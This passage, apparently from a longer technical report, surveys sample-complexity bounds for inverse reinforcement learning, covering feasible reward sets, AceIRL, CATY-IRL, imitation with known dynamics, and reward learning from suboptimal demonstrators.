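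Errors in the policy enter through L. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that only whether the expert ever takes an action matters, not how often. A learner that hasn't observed a rare action will wrongly accept rewards that penalize that action. When the learner has to estimate the policy, the theorems therefore often assume a minimum probability for every action the expert uses.

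Small errors in the estimated dynamics can distort the inferred reward much more if the learner restricts what the reward can depend on. Suppose a traveller can take either of two short cuts, each of which leads to a town if it succeeds and a ditch if it fails. The traveller always picks the one that succeeds 51% of the time over the one that succeeds 50% of the time, but the learner estimates the first figure as 49%. If the reward may depend only on where the trip ends, the learner must conclude that the traveller likes the ditch at least as much as the town. Without that restriction, a small bonus for the chosen route would explain the choice.

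Metelli and colleagues prove that the same jump can occur for rewards that stay constant over time and for rewards that separate the best action by a margin. They argue that estimating the transitions is then an inefficient way to recover the restricted set, though state-only rewards may be learnable in other ways. Transfer usually relies on restricting the reward, so this limits how much the theorems can contribute to it.

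### The lower bound and its factors

With a generator, Metelli and colleagues prove that the number of sampled transitions must, in the worst case, be at least of order

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The estimate is accurate enough if every reward in the true set is within ε, in every entry, of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. The bound holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all the samples it counts go toward learning the dynamics.

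The factor H²/ε² comes from having to detect small differences. Raising the chance of a good state by ε/H can change the return by about ε, because the agent may stay there for up to H steps. Distinguishing a probability of 0.5 from 0.5 + ε/H takes on the order of H²/ε² samples. Such a difference could be in any state-action pair, so the learner has to test all SA pairs. If the dynamics can change from step to step, it has to test them at every step, which adds the third factor of H.

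The log(1/δ) term reflects the data needed to reach confidence 1 − δ. The S beside it arises because an action can have many possible outcomes. In the hard example, an action makes some next states slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. Telling apart the roughly 2^S such patterns takes data in proportion to S.

A very simple algorithm matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every action in every state at every step equally often, and stops when its confidence intervals are narrow enough. The table shows how the formula scales, starting from 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01:

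| Change | The bound grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Twice the steps | 8 |
| Twice the steps, with dynamics that never change | 4 |
| Twice the states | 3.9 |
| Twice the actions | 2 |
| Half the error | 4 |
| Failure probability of 0.01% instead of 1% | 1.04 |

For the starting problem, the guaranteed upper bound for uniform sampling is more than 10¹⁵ transitions. That figure is too large to use in planning an experiment, so the way the bound scales is more useful than the total.

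### Exploring without a generator

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, works online and queries the expert for an action in each state it visits. It keeps a confidence interval for the reward of every state-action pair and plans its exploration to reach pairs with wide intervals. The full version focuses on policies that could still be optimal and chooses the exploration policy expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

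AceIRL's worst-case bound is of order H⁵SA/ε² steps for rewards between 0 and 1, the same as the same paper's bound for uniform sampling with a generator. Methods with matching bounds can still need very different numbers of samples in practice. In one test, the agent had to choose among four chains of states with unknown transition probabilities. AceIRL needed 10,780 samples to reach a set level of performance, random exploration needed 17,840, and uniform sampling with a generator needed 1,900.

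Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, found a gap in AceIRL's proof. The guarantee has to hold for all value functions at once, which adds a factor of S. They also criticize the error measure, which pairs each true reward with the best match in the estimated set and compares the policies that the two rewards produce. A learner that knows the expert's policy has zero error by this measure, however wrong its model of the dynamics is, because its estimated set always contains a reward that produces the expert's policy.

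### Offline and online guarantees

Zhao and colleagues instead compare the true and estimated rewards built from the same V and L. They measure error as the difference between a policy's values under the two rewards, averaged over the states the policy visits.

Their offline algorithm estimates the dynamics from the dataset and subtracts a penalty wherever data are scarce, so that with high probability no estimated reward exceeds the true one. The algorithm needs on the order of H⁴S²C/ε² episodes, where C measures coverage by averaging a ratio over all state-action pairs. The ratio is how often the evaluated policy visits a pair divided by how often the pair appears in the data. For a policy that always takes the ferry, the ratio at the ferry is 11, because the traveller took it on one trip in 11. If the data come from the expert and the evaluated policy is the expert's own, H³S²/ε² episodes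 are enough.

The online algorithm first looks for a policy that covers the environment well, then applies the offline method to the data it collects. With H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, its guarantee holds for every policy. The corresponding lower bound is H³SA × min(S,A)/ε², so it confirms the S² factor only for problems with at least as many actions as states, which are unusual.

Zhao and colleagues extend both results to new dynamics, assuming similarity conditions modeled on coverage. The other bounds on feasible rewards described here concern the original environment, unlike Villin and colleagues' bound, which concerns demonstrations under several dynamics.

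### Large state spaces

A factor of S² is impractical for a robot arm with a million states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, therefore studied linear decision processes, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Even in these processes, estimating the feasible set takes a number of expert samples at least proportional to S, because the learner must estimate the expert's policy. If the learner already knows that policy, the required exploration depends on d instead of S.

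To avoid this obstacle, they score each reward by how far the expert falls short of optimal under it. In their example, an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and soup at −1 always eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake has a shortfall of 0.01, while one that gives soup 1 and the other two −1 has a shortfall of 2. The feasible set excludes both equally. But a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a shortfall of only 0.01, because we can't learn how cake compares with soup from an expert who always eats the muffin.

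Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores without using the demonstrations, then estimates the best possible return and the expert's return for any given reward. In a linear problem, it needs on the order of H³d/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² exploration episodes, regardless of the number of states. In a tabular problem, scoring every reward takes H³SA/ε² × (S + log(1/δ)) episodes, and no algorithm can beat this by more than logarithmic factors. They did not test it empirically.

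### Can the bounds be compared?

The table gives the leading term for problems with many states and no linear structure. C is the coverage measure:

| Work | Access | Error that must stay below ε | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | Generator | Any entry of the reward | H³S²A/ε² transitions |
| Lindner and colleagues, corrected | Online | Return lost with the best-matching reward | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes |
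| Zhao and colleagues, offline | Fixed dataset | Value of one policy | H⁴S²C/ε² episodes |
| Zhao and colleagues, online | Online | Value of any policy | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes |
| Lazzati and colleagues | Online | The expert's shortfall under any reward | H³S²A/ε² episodes |

The formulas from Metelli and colleagues and from Lazzati and colleagues are not directly comparable, despite their similar form, because an episode contains H transitions and an error of 0.01 in one reward is not an error of 0.01 in a whole return. Metelli and colleagues show that a reward error of ε lowers the return by at most about 2Hε. Using this result to guarantee a loss of at most ε in the return would take on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² transitions.

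Metelli and colleagues also require accuracy in states that no policy can reach, which is possible only with a generative model. Ranking the algorithms by the powers of H in their sample-complexity bounds would be a mistake.

### Is IRL harder than reinforcement learning?

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the best possible error rate for ordinary reinforcement learning as √(H³SA/N) after N episodes. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. Scoring all possible rewards takes about S times as many episodes.

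However, Lazzati and colleagues prove the same lower bound for reward-free exploration, in which there is no expert and the learner must prepare for any reward it might be given later. When CATY-IRL scores only one reward, the extra factor of S disappears. The extra samples are therefore needed to evaluate every possible reward, not to infer goals from behavior. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe IRL as "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense.

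The theorems show that estimating the whole feasible set of rewards takes more data than finding one good policy. They do not show that IRL is harder in general, or which reward in the set is the true one.

These polynomial bounds are consistent with the exponential search in the tree example because S is the total number of states, and a tree with 20 binary choices has about two million.

### Do the theorems favor model-based methods?

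The algorithms of Metelli, Lindner, Zhao and their colleagues all estimate transition probabilities. Metelli and colleagues define a learning algorithm as one that returns the feasible set of an estimated decision process, so their lower bound formally covers only methods that build a model. The lower bounds of Zhao and colleagues and of Lazzati and colleagues apply to any algorithm that meets their accuracy requirement, whether or not it builds a model. None of these results separates model-free from model-based methods, which would require a proof that every model-free method needs more data than some model-based method on the same task, with the same measure of error.

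The task itself also favors learning a model, because a learner that can give the correct reward for every choice of V and L has in effect recovered the whole table of transition probabilities. When L and the current state's value are zero, and V is 1 in a single next state and 0 in all others, the reward is −P(s'|s,a).

A method that returns one reward, as GLADIUS does, has an easier task. One factor of S in Zhao and colleagues' bounds measures how many value functions the guarantee must cover, and it nearly disappears when there are only a few. A model-free method that returns one reward might therefore need less data than the S² bounds suggest, but so might a model-based one.

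### Imitating with known transitions

Knowing the dynamics provably reduces the number of demonstrations needed for imitation. In a problem with S states and episodes of H steps, a learner that has seen N demonstrations may have a chance of around S/N, at each step, of reaching a state where it has never seen the expert act. Behavior cloning's worst-case loss is H² times the error per step, so here it is of order SH²/N.

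*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that behavior cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, and that no method can do better in the worst case when the transitions are unknown. That limit holds even if the learner can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it visits.

MIMIC-MD, Rajaraman and colleagues' 2020 algorithm for known transitions, copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover. Elsewhere, it uses the transition probabilities to choose actions that keep its distribution of states close to the expert's, which lets it recover from mistakes. The bound on its loss falls to SH^(3/2)/N, which at 100 steps requires a tenth as many demonstrations as the bound for unknown transitions. Rajaraman and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can improve the dependence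 on H in general, even with only three states. The improvement from knowing the transitions assumes a deterministic expert. For an expert who randomizes, as a soft-optimal one does, the 2020 guarantee is no better with known transitions than without them.

A learner that is given the dynamics needs fewer demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues add that GAIL and AIRL can be seen as sample-based approximate solutions to the known-transition problem. A model-free learner may therefore get some of the same benefit by interacting with the environment.

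*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that exploration and demonstrations cannot fully replace each other when the learner sees only features of the expert's behavior, not its actions. In the worst case, the learner needs an amount of exploration proportional to 1/ε² even if it knows the expert's average features exactly, and a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² even if it knows the dynamics exactly.

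Known dynamics can help more when the learner also knows the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, try to match the expert's whole distribution of returns, including how much risk the expert takes. When the transitions are known, this takes on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations, regardless of the number of states (S) or actions (A). When the transitions are unknown, their bound grows with S, A and H⁶/ε³. If the reward is unknown but the transitions are known, SAH³/ε² demonstrations contain enough information, but Lazzati and Metelli leave open how to compute the policy efficiently.

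A learner can estimate the centroid (the average feasible reward) for a strictly optimal expert without knowing the dynamics, but it has to see the expert act in every state the expert visits. In Lazzati and Metelli's analysis, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how often the rarest of these states appears. If the expert visits 100 states and each appears in at least 1% of episodes, about 760 demonstrations reduce the chance of missing any state to at most 5%.

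### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The bounds on feasible rewards assume that the expert is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds weaker demonstrators to an optimal one and assumes that the learner knows a measure of how far each falls short. The extra demonstrators can greatly shrink the feasible set, but the smaller set is statistically harder to estimate than the set from a single expert. Uniform sampling is still the best strategy in the worst case if the weaker demonstrators are close enough to optimal.

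*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that demonstrators are optimal. The learner receives an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. Suppose one driver always takes the short cut, another always takes the road, and each loses at most 0.1 compared with the best route. With p = 0.5 and no reward for the roads themselves, the short-cut driver's limit gives w ≤ 0.2 and the road driver's gives w ≥ −0.2.

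Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set as long as the earlier limits stay the same. Kim and colleagues also prove that good coverage can make the remaining rewards nearly consistent with the unseen optimal policy, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. But these results assume exact knowledge of how often each demonstrator visits each state-action pair, so they don't give the number of demonstrations needed. Because a constant reward also satisfies every limit, the method picks the reward that most favors the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be worse.

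Kim and colleagues call the framework "model-free" because it does not assume a probabilistic model of the demonstrators' choices. As this report uses the terms, the exact version is model-based because its constraints contain the transition probabilities.

They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the demonstrators' average behavior.

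A second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems that required up to five tool calls. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators and 64% with one. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%, worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues note that the limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.
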